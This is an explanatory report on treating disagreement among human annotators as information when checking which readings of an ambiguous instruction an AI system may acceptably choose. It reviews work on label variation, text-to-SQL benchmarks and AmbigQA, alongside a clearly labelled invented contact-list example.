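# Using disagreement among human annotators to define the range of acceptable readings of an instruction

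## Why one expected reading is not enough to check an AI system

Instructions in ordinary language often have more than one possible meaning, and an AI system that tidies a spreadsheet or writes a database query has to choose one before it acts. To check whether it chooses well, developers run it on test instructions and compare each result with the one they expected. The expected result usually reflects one person's reading of the instruction, quite often the developer's own. The developer counts any different result as an error, even when the system's reading is one that many sensible people would share. With only one reading to compare against, the developer cannot tell these cases from real errors.

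One remedy is to ask several people what the instruction means and build the standard from their answers, treating their disagreements as information. A *reading* is one definite meaning that a person or system gives to an instruction, question or sentence. An *annotator* (or rater) is a person whom researchers ask to label a text, state its meaning or judge an output. The *gold label* is the single answer counted as correct for a test item, usually the annotators' majority choice. A *reference set* is the list of readings against which a developer checks the system's reading. *Rater spread* is how the annotators' choices are distributed across the readings of one item.

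### A contact list with duplicates

From here on, this report uses an invented example, including a made-up survey and made-up numbers. Someone keeps contacts in a spreadsheet and tells an AI assistant, "Remove duplicates from the contact list and keep the latest." The list has three rows.

| Row | Name | Phone | City | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | 555-0101 | (blank) | 2 June |
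| 2 | Ben Cole | 555-0177 | Leeds | 9 September |
| 3 | Ana Ruiz | 555-0148 | Porto | 14 January |

Twenty annotators see the instruction and four readings of it. Each first picks one reading, then marks every reading he or she would accept (the annotator's *response set*).

| Reading | What the assistant does | What remains of Ana Ruiz | First choice | Would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keeps each person's most recently updated row | 555-0101, no city | 11 | 19 |
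| B | Keeps the row lowest in the file | 555-0148, Porto | 7 | 17 |
| C | Merges the rows, keeping the newest value in each field | 555-0101, Porto | 1 | 9 |
| D | Deletes every contact except the newest | Nothing; only Ben Cole is left | 1 | 1 |

The person who chose D later withdraws it as a slip.

If only one of the four readings counts as correct, a developer who happened to read the instruction as B would fail an assistant that did A, although eleven of the twenty people picked A and nineteen would accept it. A developer who read it as A would give B and D the same failing mark, even though B leaves every person in the file and D deletes most of an address book.

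### Ambiguity, vagueness and underspecification

An instruction can be unclear because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. An *ambiguous* word or sentence has several distinct meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A *vague* word has one meaning with unclear limits. The paper's example is "tall", which clearly refers to height, although no particular height makes a person tall. A word can be both ambiguous and vague, since a reader who takes "harmful" to mean emotionally harmful will still meet borderline cases.

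*Underspecification* occurs when the words are clear enough but a detail is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto who announces a visit to one of the sisters. No word in the announcement has two meanings, but the listener doesn't know which city the speaker will visit.

Authors draw this last boundary in different places. *LHAW* (2026), a work on AI agents that carry out long tasks, uses "underspecification" only for requests that an agent cannot complete without the missing information. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) uses it more widely, for any request that, even with its context, does not identify the one sequence of actions the user intended. The wider sense suits the contact list better, because an assistant can finish that job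 in several ways without the missing detail.

The contact list instruction has all three kinds of unclarity. "Latest" is ambiguous because it can mean most recent in time or last in order, which is the difference between A and B. "Keep the latest" is also ambiguous because it can apply to each group of duplicates or to the whole list, and D applies it to the whole list. The instruction is underspecified because it doesn't cover an older row that holds a city when the newer row has none, and C is one way to fill that gap. "Duplicates" is vague because it is unclear whether "Ana Ruiz" and "A. Ruiz" with the same phone number count as duplicates. None of the four readings addresses this, so the list of readings is incomplete.

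A reference set works best for ambiguity, because the separate meanings can be listed. When a word is vague, people disagree about where to draw the line, and a list of readings can include only some of the places they might draw it.

Context also rules out readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an order for filet mignon doesn't specify whether the meat should be raw or cooked, but a customer will complain about raw meat in a restaurant and not at a butcher's. If the contact file had no "last updated" column, reading A would be hard to carry out and most people would presumably drop it. So annotators who see only the sentence are judging a slightly different case from the one the assistant handles with the file open.

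### What a single gold label does to a score

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of raters deciding whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American rater may hear an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. The paper defines the valid response set, *V*, as every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable reading, so here *V* contains both yes and no.

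The usual score is the probability that the system's answer equals the gold label. Guerdan and colleagues instead define true performance as the probability that the answer is anywhere in the valid set. As long as the gold label is in that set, every answer that matches it is also valid, so the usual score can only be equal to true performance or too low. In their simulation, the shortfall grew with the proportion of items that had more than one correct answer. Because the data were artificial, this result shows the direction of the error but not its size in any real test.

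The best evidence for the size of the problem comes from text-to-SQL systems, which turn English questions into queries in the database language SQL. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a request for the average rental price per day of some films. If two films cost $6 each, one rented for two days and the other for six, averaging their daily prices gives ($3 + $1)/2 = $2.00. Dividing the average price by the average rental time gives $6/4 = $1.50. Both are fair readings of the request.

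BIRD and Spider, the standard test collections in this field, have one reference query per question. Xu and colleagues found 156 BIRD questions, a tenth of those they examined, whose answer changes under a second reading of this sort. On 79 questions where both readings were valid, four language models averaged 25% when only the reference query counted as correct and 57% when either reading did. This 32-point gap applies only to questions with a known second reading, so it can't be added to a model's overall BIRD score. On these questions, a model's score depends largely on guessing the habits of whoever wrote the benchmark. For instance, when several rows tie for first place, the queries written for BIRD and Spider return one of them, while those Spider took from two older datasets mostly return them all.

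A mismatch with the gold query can have other causes too. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between ambiguous questions, clear questions with a faulty gold query, and clear questions that the system got wrong, and reports finding all three in BIRD. One question asks how many male patients with a certain history did not stay in hospital. The gold query counts examinations, so a man with two examinations counts twice, whereas a system's query counted each man once. The gold query suits someone measuring the hospital's workload, and the system's query suits someone counting people. Both queries return 2 on BIRD's own test database, so the official check did not detect the difference. The same would happen with a contact list in which everyone's newest row was also the lowest. A and B would produce identical files, and the developer could not tell which reading the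 assistant took.

The gold query for another question, about the youngest patient with an abnormal protein level, contains a coding error, and none of the ten systems in the study matched it.

Still, not every alternative reading is acceptable. Xu and colleagues also report a question about molecules "with double bonded oxygen". The reference query counts any molecule that has an oxygen atom and a double bond somewhere, but two language models acting as reviewers accepted only the reading in which the oxygen atom is part of the double bond. The question's wording supports only the reviewers' reading, so the reference query is wrong.

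Human review does not always catch tests that accept only one reading of an instruction. SWE-bench is a collection of real programming tasks graded by automatic tests, and many of its task descriptions allowed several readings while the tests covered only one. In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks to remove such faults, and kept 500 under the name SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 of those 500, all tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The auditors found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138, and in 35.5% the tests required details of the program that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions.

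The audit covered tasks that a strong model kept failing. Such tasks are probably flawed more often than the rest, so 59.4% is surely too high for the whole collection. But the audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is roughly one in six of the 500 even if all the others were sound. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the successor's tasks are broken. Some of these faults, such as tests that accept incomplete solutions, don't concern the meaning of the task.

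For some subjects, removing the unclear items would remove most of the test. Guerdan and colleagues make this point about judgments of safety and harm, which many people regard as entirely subjective.

### Why the developer's own reading seems like the only one

Research on insurance contracts suggests that a developer may not notice when an instruction is unclear, because people overestimate how many others share their reading. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson (2008), in *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation*, asked sixty people in a park whether a worker's lung disease, caused by contaminated sand in the air, counted as damage from "pollution". 45% said yes, 42% said no and the rest couldn't decide. On average, those who said yes guessed that 60.5% of the others would agree with them, and those who said no guessed 63.4%, so both groups tended to think they were in the majority.

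Judges were no better at predicting how many others would agree with them, although interpreting such language is part of their work. Only four of the 33 judges who read the pollution case said yes, and those four expected about 70% of other judges to agree.

Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 1,380 recruits and 46 sets of insurance scenarios. In one of these, a policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph", and a strong wind drives waves into a house, which leaves it unclear whether the wind caused the damage. On scenarios written to be disputable, participants overestimated agreement with their own answer by about 15 percentage points on average. The error varied widely, and where nearly everyone agreed, people sometimes underestimated the agreement slightly. Participants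 also split on some scenarios that the researchers had thought were clear, and the researchers concluded that they had probably shown some of the same bias themselves.

That admission is the part most relevant to someone designing tests for an AI system. The 15 points may not carry over from an insurance clause to a spreadsheet command. But a developer who read the contact-list instruction as B would be in a minority of seven out of twenty, and would quite likely think it was the majority. Trying harder to be fair may not help much, so the developer needs other people's answers. In an earlier experiment that Solan and colleagues describe, psychologists warned participants about the bias, but the warning did not significantly reduce it.

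### Common, acceptable and intended readings

The annotators' answers are useful for finding which readings are acceptable, in the sense that a reasonable person could take the words that way, rather than which reading is most common. A is the most common, with eleven first choices, but the second count bears more directly on acceptability. It strongly favours A and B, leaves C in doubt at nine of twenty, and shows no remaining support for D, which had one supporter before. The two questions need separate answers because most people would accept B even though most did not choose it.

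The *intended* reading depends on what the person who typed the instruction meant, and none of the twenty annotators typed it. An owner might always add new details at the bottom of the file and use software that changes the "last updated" date whenever somebody opens a row. That owner would mean B, and an assistant that did A might throw away the good phone numbers, even though nineteen of the annotators would accept A. Another owner may never have thought about which row should survive, and would be content with either.

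Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, build this difference into a formal account of instructions. They write *Y* for the one output the user has in mind and ⟦*T*⟧ for the set of all outputs that would satisfy the user, which always includes *Y*. ⟦*T*⟧ is large when the user is indifferent to some detail, and variation in that detail does no harm. An unstated preference makes ⟦*T*⟧ smaller, and a system that misses the preference has failed even if it broke no explicit condition. They also describe users who discover a preference only when they see a result. The owner of the contact list might notice that Ana Ruiz's city is missing from A's output and realise that they should have asked for a merge.

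The set ⟦*T*⟧ depends on what a particular user wants, including wishes the user hasn't stated. Annotators who have only the words and some context can say what a reasonable reader might take the words to mean, so the set they supply differs somewhat from ⟦*T*⟧ and may include outputs this user would hate.

Courts have long faced the same gap between what words ordinarily mean and what the people using them intended. The aim in interpreting a contract is to carry out what the parties intended, but as Solan and colleagues explain, judges often use the ordinary meaning of the words as a stand-in. That usually works, but it could not in an English case of 1864. A contract called for cotton to leave Bombay for Liverpool in 1863 on a ship named *Peerless*, and two ships of that name sailed from India to England that year, one in October and one in December. The court accepted the buyer's argument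 that the two sides had different ships in mind and had therefore never made a contract. A survey of cotton merchants might have established that both ships fitted the words, but it could not have identified a shared intention because the parties had none.

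## Disagreement as information: human label variation and perspectivist annotation

Machine learning teams have long asked several annotators to label each item, but usually only to arrive at one gold label. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023) describes how teams remove the resulting disagreement. They train annotators to apply the labels the same way, have them discuss disputed items until they agree, or take a majority vote. Voting is the quickest, cheapest and most common method.

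A majority vote makes sense if every item has one true label that annotators sometimes miss. Independent mistakes tend to cancel out, so the true label should collect the most votes. Dawid and Skene published a statistical refinement in 1979 that keeps the same assumption. As Xu and Jurgens (2026) explain in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, methods of this family give each item a single hidden true label *z* and each annotator *j* a set of error rates *a*ⱼ. If *y*ⱼ is the label that annotator *j* chose, the probability of all the labels on one item is

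P(labels) = Σ_z P(*z*) · Π_j P(*y*ⱼ | *z*, *a*ⱼ)

The method estimates the error rates that make the labels across the whole dataset most probable, then computes the most likely *z* for each item. The formula allows only one *z* per item. In the contact-list survey, choosing either the most recently updated row (reading A) or the row lowest in the file (reading B) as *z* would mean treating at least nine of the 20 first choices as errors.

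Critics of merging annotators' labels argue that competent annotators disagree, that they still disagree when more of them are asked, and that their disagreements depend on the text or the annotator rather than on chance. If all three claims are true, merging the labels discards information. Some of these claims have better evidence than others.

### Disagreement among competent annotators

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) describes a task in which annotators named the relation between two marked terms in medical sentences. One sentence said that patients with kidney failure who received gadolinium agents show signs of a type of fibrosis. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Under the official definitions, a cause is sufficient for its effect, while a side effect is only a possibility. The sentence doesn't make that distinction, and most experts couldn't tell which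 relation it expressed. The experts agreed on just 30% of the sentences.

Expertise sometimes made annotators less faithful to the text. One sentence mentions the physician who first identified the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease, but doesn't say that one causes the other. Medical experts marked "causes" anyway because they knew it to be true, while lay annotators relied on the wording.

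Specialists also differ on tasks that seem objective. Cabitza and colleagues report a study in which 13 radiology experts diagnosed 427 images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the images. A patient either has the condition or doesn't, so when these experts disagreed, some of them were presumably wrong.

### What happens when more people answer

The best evidence on whether disagreement lasts comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). For *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five NLI collections, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Raters used a slider that ran from −50 (the hypothesis is definitely false)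 to 50 (definitely true). After the researchers removed raters who were unreliable or gave too few usable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

If raters made random errors around one true answer, their ratings should form a single hump, perhaps a wide one for a hard pair. If they held two different views, the ratings should form two humps. A small sample can show a second hump by accident, so the researchers set aside ten ratings per pair, fitted curves to the rest, and checked which curve better predicted the ten. About 20% of the pairs had a substantial second hump. In one, raters disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. Most pairs had one hump, however, so a single label was a fair summary of them.

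Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 items from two NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI, and for each of 1,532 items from a related task. To keep out careless workers, the researchers made annotators pass a test of items on which over 95% of people had agreed. About one in ten of the items they labeled afterward was a hidden check of the same kind, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 75% on these checks.

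Some of the original disagreement disappeared with more annotators. Three of the five original annotators had said that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that the text leaves this open. In other cases the disagreement remained. For example, the new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding under a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

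The new majority differed from the old on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had picked only items on which the first five annotators split three to two, so the changed labels make up about 4% and 5% of the full SNLI and MNLI sets.

Asking more people shows that a disagreement is stable, but not that both sides are right, since a common misunderstanding would be just as stable. Some later projects, such as VariErr, therefore ask annotators for their reasons as well as their labels.

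### Does more context settle the matter?

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that annotators disagreed more when they saw more context. They were testing whether annotators disagree only because they see isolated sentences and imagine different surroundings. They showed people a pair of words, then the sentences containing them, then a whole paragraph, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. In one case, people agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, but after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group judged the hypothesis false and a smaller group still thought it open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call this result exploratory and point out that longer texts are harder work, which could itself make ratings more erratic. But fatigue should widen a single cluster of ratings, and the evidence for separate clusters also grew between words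 and sentences, though not between sentences and paragraphs.

Premises in SNLI began as photo captions, so Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, could have the same five people judge a hypothesis first against the caption and then against the photo. They did this for 225 items that SNLI had labelled neutral. With the photo, disagreement fell on 63 items and rose on 85. These counts are rough because, with only five people per item, one changed answer can move an item from one group to the other. Average entropy, a measure of spread that is zero when everyone agrees, rose from 0.47 to 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. The results show no sign of the general drop in disagreement that one might expect from a photo.

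The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Their ratings averaged 4.67 on captions that split them three to two and 5.39 on captions where all five agreed. So they were somewhat less sure about the divisive captions, but mostly they weren't guessing.

Context can rule out a reading of an instruction, as in the order for filet mignon, but it can also suggest new ones. Annotators who see the contact file might notice the dates and drop reading B, or notice that the owner always adds new rows at the bottom and adopt it. A developer should still show them the file, but shouldn't expect this to shorten the list of readings.

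### Where the differences come from

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that thirteen language models disagreed with human coders mostly on the texts that divided the humans, and that the models also disagreed more with one another on those texts. Random slips should be spread across all texts, so something about these texts, or about the rules for labelling them, seems to produce the disagreement. The comparison doesn't show which, and the models aren't fully independent evidence because they learned from human writing.

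The textual causes of disagreement are harder to identify. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, studied words in ChaosNLI such as "not", "every", "most" and "only", which change which inferences are safe. For example, "some dogs bark" implies that some animals bark, but "no dogs bark" doesn't imply that no animals do. Features of this kind explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement and couldn't identify the most disputed items, even though a reader could easily lose track of which inferences hold. Choi didn't test every feature of the text, and ChaosNLI contains few easy items for comparison. Still, scanning for logical words is probably a poor way to predict which instructions will divide readers.

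In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who labelled the same NLI items and explained each choice. One chose "neutral" more often than the rest, and another favoured "contradiction". After subtracting much of the item's own content, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise who had written an answer. It was right 57% of the time from a single answer and 96% of the time from the average of fifty, compared with 25% for guessing. Part of this accuracy comes from writing style, since one annotator wrote longer explanations. The result shows that the annotators had steady habits, but it doesn't measure how differently they understood the sentences.

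Annotators' group membership explains only part of their disagreement. According to Xu and Jurgens, traits such as gender, race and political outlook influence judgments of toxic language but don't consistently account for differences in NLI. They also cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about a quarter of the time, so labels still contain a good deal of ordinary noise. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) sensibly recommend treating observed variation as a mixture of signal and error from the start.

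Even so, merging labels discards the part of disagreement that is signal. A gold label of "entailment" looks the same whether 100 people agreed or 50 did. In one emotion-recognition study that Cabitza and colleagues describe, raters on average agreed with the majority less than half the time, so the majority label represented few raters well. Merging also discards annotators' reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations on items where the pattern of disagreement had changed between caption and photo, and in 157 pairs the annotator had kept the label but changed the reason.

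### From crowd truth to perspectivism

Aroyo and Welty concluded that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. Their more modest practical proposal, *crowd truth*, lets each worker mark several relations for a sentence, then adds up the marks to get a profile. On one sentence all 13 marks went to "symptom", and on another 16 marks were spread over eight options. One gold label per sentence would not show that the first sentence is clear and the second isn't. In their experiments, the profile stopped changing much at about 15 workers per sentence.

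The proposal depends only on the claim that a sentence can have several reasonable interpretations, which is weaker than relativism. Aroyo and Welty themselves mark down workers who keep disagreeing with everybody, which would make little sense if every answer were equally true.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls plausible differences between annotators' labels *human label variation*, to distinguish them from errors such as lapses of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because the word implies that the views can't all be right. She accepts a single gold label where people largely agree, for example on whether an image contains a bird, but objects to one for questions such as whether a comment is toxic. She also uses an earlier phrase, "a range of acceptable annotations", which is close to what a reference set is meant to contain.

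Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, extend the argument to testing. Researchers had begun to train models on unmerged labels but still scored them against one gold label. Basile and colleagues point out that machine translation has long had scoring methods that accept several reference translations, because a sentence can have several good translations. They want similar methods for tasks that involve interpreting a sentence's meaning. A reference set of acceptable readings applies the same idea to instructions.

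The general name for this outlook is *perspectivism*, the view that annotators' separate judgments should be kept rather than merged into a gold label. Cabitza and colleagues distinguish *weak* perspectivism, which collects many judgments but may still reduce them to one label, from *strong* perspectivism, which keeps them all through training or testing.

Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from seven conferences between 2020 and 2025 and describe a "consensus trap" in which teams still treat human disagreement as technical noise. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go beyond the claim that variation is useful and argue that preserving it is a value in itself (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). They are writing about data in which people choose the better of two AI replies, where the differences reflect what people value.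 A developer who checks readings of a spreadsheet command doesn't need this stronger claim to justify keeping several readings, because the score will be wrong without them.

### The case for a single label

Sometimes people need one rule, however much they disagree about it. A social media company has to apply one policy to every post, and a court has to issue one ruling. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank accept this and point to courts that decide by majority and publish the dissenting opinions with the ruling.

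Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. *Descriptive* annotation records how people judge, so their differences are part of the result. *Prescriptive* annotation asks people to apply one stated standard, so a difference means that somebody misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap. Neither is better in general, but a team that doesn't choose between them gets data that is neither a proper survey of opinion nor the result of applying one standard.

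To show the contrast, they split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
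| A question about set criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, while a short definition had no noticeable effect. A wide spread of labels may therefore reflect thin guidelines more than the texts themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and a review of earlier work, treats thin guidelines as a fault in their own right and reserves the word "ambiguity" for annotation instructions that don't give enough information to determine the label. The natural remedy is to write better instructions.

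Aroyo and Welty argue that guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One set of official guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree, but they will mislabel the sentence.

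Each side is right in some cases, depending on who will have read the guidelines. A moderation company writes its own policy and can train its system on it. But a user who types "keep the latest" has never seen the developer's annotation guidelines. If those guidelines told annotators that "latest" means "most recently updated", the annotators would agree almost perfectly on reading A, and the developer would learn nothing about how users understand the word.

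Another compromise, which Basile and colleagues trace to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, is to test systems only on items that annotators agree about. Basile and colleagues object that this loses information. It would be a particularly odd way to check how an assistant interprets instructions, because it removes the instructions on which interpretation matters most.

### What a developer assumes in using annotators' readings

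A developer who builds a reference set from annotators' readings collects them descriptively, by asking annotators how they understand the instruction, but scores prescriptively, by setting a rule that any reading on the list passes. This is strong perspectivism in that the test keeps several readings, although the list doesn't record how many annotators favoured each one.

The collecting stage still needs careful guidelines. These should be as clear as possible, even though the instruction to the assistant ("remove duplicates and keep the latest") should stay as unclear as its author left it. If annotators are asked only what the assistant should do, some will report what the words mean and others what they would like done with their own contacts, and the developer will get a mixture of the two.

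Inferring that a reading is acceptable because some people read the instruction that way is a further step. It works better for meaning than for taste, because words get their ordinary meaning from how people who share a language use and understand them. If seven of twenty competent readers take "the latest" to mean the last row, that is direct evidence that the phrase can mean the last row. People can also often recognise a reading they didn't choose, as many of the twenty did with B.

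Suppose instead that seven of twenty people find a joke offensive. This shows how common the reaction is in that group, but it isn't a reason for the other thirteen to share it, or to think that a system that calls the joke harmless has misunderstood anything. A rule that accepted every reaction with some support would accept nearly everything. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) found substantial divergence even in a fairly homogeneous group of annotators. Basile and colleagues think that personal differences stay fairly small on matters of fact but grow quickly once opinions, values and feelings are involved.

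The choice of annotators matters for meaning too. A panel of Americans might never find the reading of "Cheesehead" that a Dutch user has in mind. But it is easier to say who should be on the panel for meaning than for taste, since the annotators should share the language and setting of the people who will use the system.

The NLI studies support this step only indirectly. Their annotators chose labels or moved sliders, and two people can choose different labels while understanding a sentence the same way. Those who disagreed about the woman with headphones probably agreed on what "headphones" means but differed over how safely one can infer music. The studies establish that stable disagreement is common enough to matter, but to learn which *readings* people have in mind, researchers have to ask for them, as they did for the AmbiEnt dataset.

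We also can't tell from the spread of answers whether people disagree about meaning or about preference. Gruber and colleagues warn of circular reasoning, in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then take that subjectivity as proof that the disagreement is legitimate. For example, nine people would accept reading C of the contact list, which merges the two rows for Ana Ruiz. They may think "keep the latest" can mean the latest value in each field, or they may hate to lose her city. The first reason supports putting C in the reference set, while the second is a reason to ask the owner of the list.

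## AmbigQA and AmbiEnt: two ways to list the readings of a text

Annotators for two English datasets, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt, listed the readings of a text by writing *disambiguating rewrites*, minimal rewordings that each leave only one reading. For the contact list, a rewrite for reading A might be "Remove duplicates from the contact list and keep each person's most recently updated row". A rewrite for B would end "and keep the row lowest in the file".

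Anyone listing the readings of a text has to decide when two readings are different enough to need separate entries. AmbigQA separates readings of a question that lead to different answers, while AmbiEnt separates readings of a sentence that allow different conclusions.

### AmbigQA: finding readings by looking for answers

Questions typed into a search engine often look clear until somebody tries to answer them. *AMBIGQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) took 14,042 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Any two annotators' answers to a test question matched only 49.2% of the time, though earlier researchers had assumed that each question had one answer.

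One person asked when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. According to Wikipedia, it had its world premiere in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas in the United Kingdom and the United States on 16 November. The dataset therefore lists two readings, one about the premiere and one about the cinema release.

| Rewrite of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When did the film come out at the Odeon Leicester Square? | 4 November 2001 |
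| When did the film come out in cinemas? | 16 November 2001 |

For each question in the development and test data, two annotators separately looked for every plausible answer, using a search box limited to English Wikipedia. If they found more than one, they minimally edited the question for each answer so that only that answer was correct. A third annotator, who could also search Wikipedia, then saw both lists and the pages the first two had opened. This annotator either marked each list as correct or incorrect, or combined the valid entries into a new list. The researchers skipped this third step for the 37% of questions where the first two lists matched exactly.

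Some questions could have endless readings. The answer to when "the new family guy season" comes out changes every year, so annotators covered at most the three most recent seasons before 2018. They could also skip questions they found too ambiguous or subjective, so the dataset leaves out some of the hardest cases.

In a sample of 100 questions, the most common source of ambiguity (39%) was an unclear reference to an event. For example, a question about the marriage of two characters in the series *Grey's Anatomy* is ambiguous because they marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. Another 23% referred unclearly to a person or thing, as in a question about the career of Clay Matthews, a name shared by two American football players.

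The wording of a question often doesn't show that it is ambiguous. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to judge from the question alone whether it was ambiguous, and it was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common answer. A system that rewrote questions before searching produced one about where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed "in 2017", although the film came out in 2012. Similarly, an annotator who sees "keep the latest" without the contact file can't tell that the newest row and the lowest row are different rows.

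About half of the development questions and 56% of the test questions had more than one answer. The figure was 47% in the training data, where each question had one annotator and no validator. Min and colleagues think that annotators working alone missed some answers. The training data is best compared with the development data, because the test data contains more hard questions. In the original Google collection, five annotators looked for an answer to each test question, and only one looked for an answer to each of the others. AmbigQA's source kept any question that at least one annotator could answer, so hard questions were more likely to get into the test data. The gap between the training and development data is only about four points, so the second annotator and the validator seldom changed whether a question counted as ambiguous.

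### How AmbigQA scores a system's list

A system that takes the AmbigQA test has to produce its own list of rewrites and answers. Suppose the system gives *m* pairs and the reference set has *n*. The credit for the system's pair *i*, with rewrite *x*ᵢ and answer *y*ᵢ, is

*c*ᵢ = max_j 1[*y*ᵢ ∈ *Y*ⱼ] · *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x̄*ⱼ)

*Y*ⱼ is the set of accepted wordings for reference answer *j*, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Jeffrey Jordan". The term 1[…] equals 1 if the system's answer is in that set and 0 if it isn't. The function *f* measures, from 0 to 1, how similar the system's rewrite is to the reference rewrite *x̄*ⱼ. The credits then give

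precision = Σ*c*ᵢ / *m*, recall = Σ*c*ᵢ / *n*, F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers set *f* to 1 to score the answers alone. A system that gave only the cinema release date for the Harry Potter film would have a precision of 1, a recall of ½ and an F1 of 0.67. A system that gave both dates and an invented third would score higher despite the wrong date, with a precision of ⅔, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.80.

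That is reasonable when the task is to list every reading. But an assistant that deletes rows can follow only one reading, and the developer mainly wants to know whether that reading is acceptable. With one output, precision measures this, while recall also penalizes the assistant for omitting readings it could not have followed at the same time.

Scoring the rewrites is harder. AmbigQA prefers a measure that compares the words each rewrite adds to or removes from the original question. For "Who made the play the crucible?", the reference rewrite changes "made" to "wrote". A system that only adds "in 2012" gets zero, even though its question looks almost the same as the reference. The measure correctly ignores words kept from the original question, but it also gives too little credit to a good rewrite that is worded differently from the reference. A developer who compares an assistant's stated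 reading with a reference set will have the same problem, and will need someone to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

### How well AmbigQA's annotators agreed

The first-stage annotators were full-time workers who had passed a qualification test and received detailed feedback. When Min and colleagues scored these annotators' answers against each other, the F1 was 60.8. Yet on 76% of questions, everything the annotators wrote passed validation. Their lists were identical on 37% of questions, and on another 39% the lists differed but the third annotator accepted both. On the remaining 24%, one annotator had missed a valid answer or included an invalid one.

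Two co-authors also checked a sample of 50 validations and agreed with the workers at an F1 of 89.0. People apparently agree much more about whether a proposed answer is valid than about which answers to propose. The higher figure does not account for answers that nobody proposed. For a question about the year computers first used chips, for instance, the dataset gives 1962, the date of a prototype, and omits 1974, when chips first appeared in a production model.

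Agreement is much lower when people have to say whether a question is ambiguous. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition*, had three raters judge computer systems' answers to questions from the same source as AmbigQA's. Pairs of raters agreed on whether a question was ambiguous only 61.3% of the time (kappa 0.23). All three called "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, because it could be about a player, a team, or any person including coaches, but they disagreed on the readings. One rated the Pittsburgh Steelers, the team with the most rings, "definitely correct", another "possibly correct" and the third "definitely incorrect".

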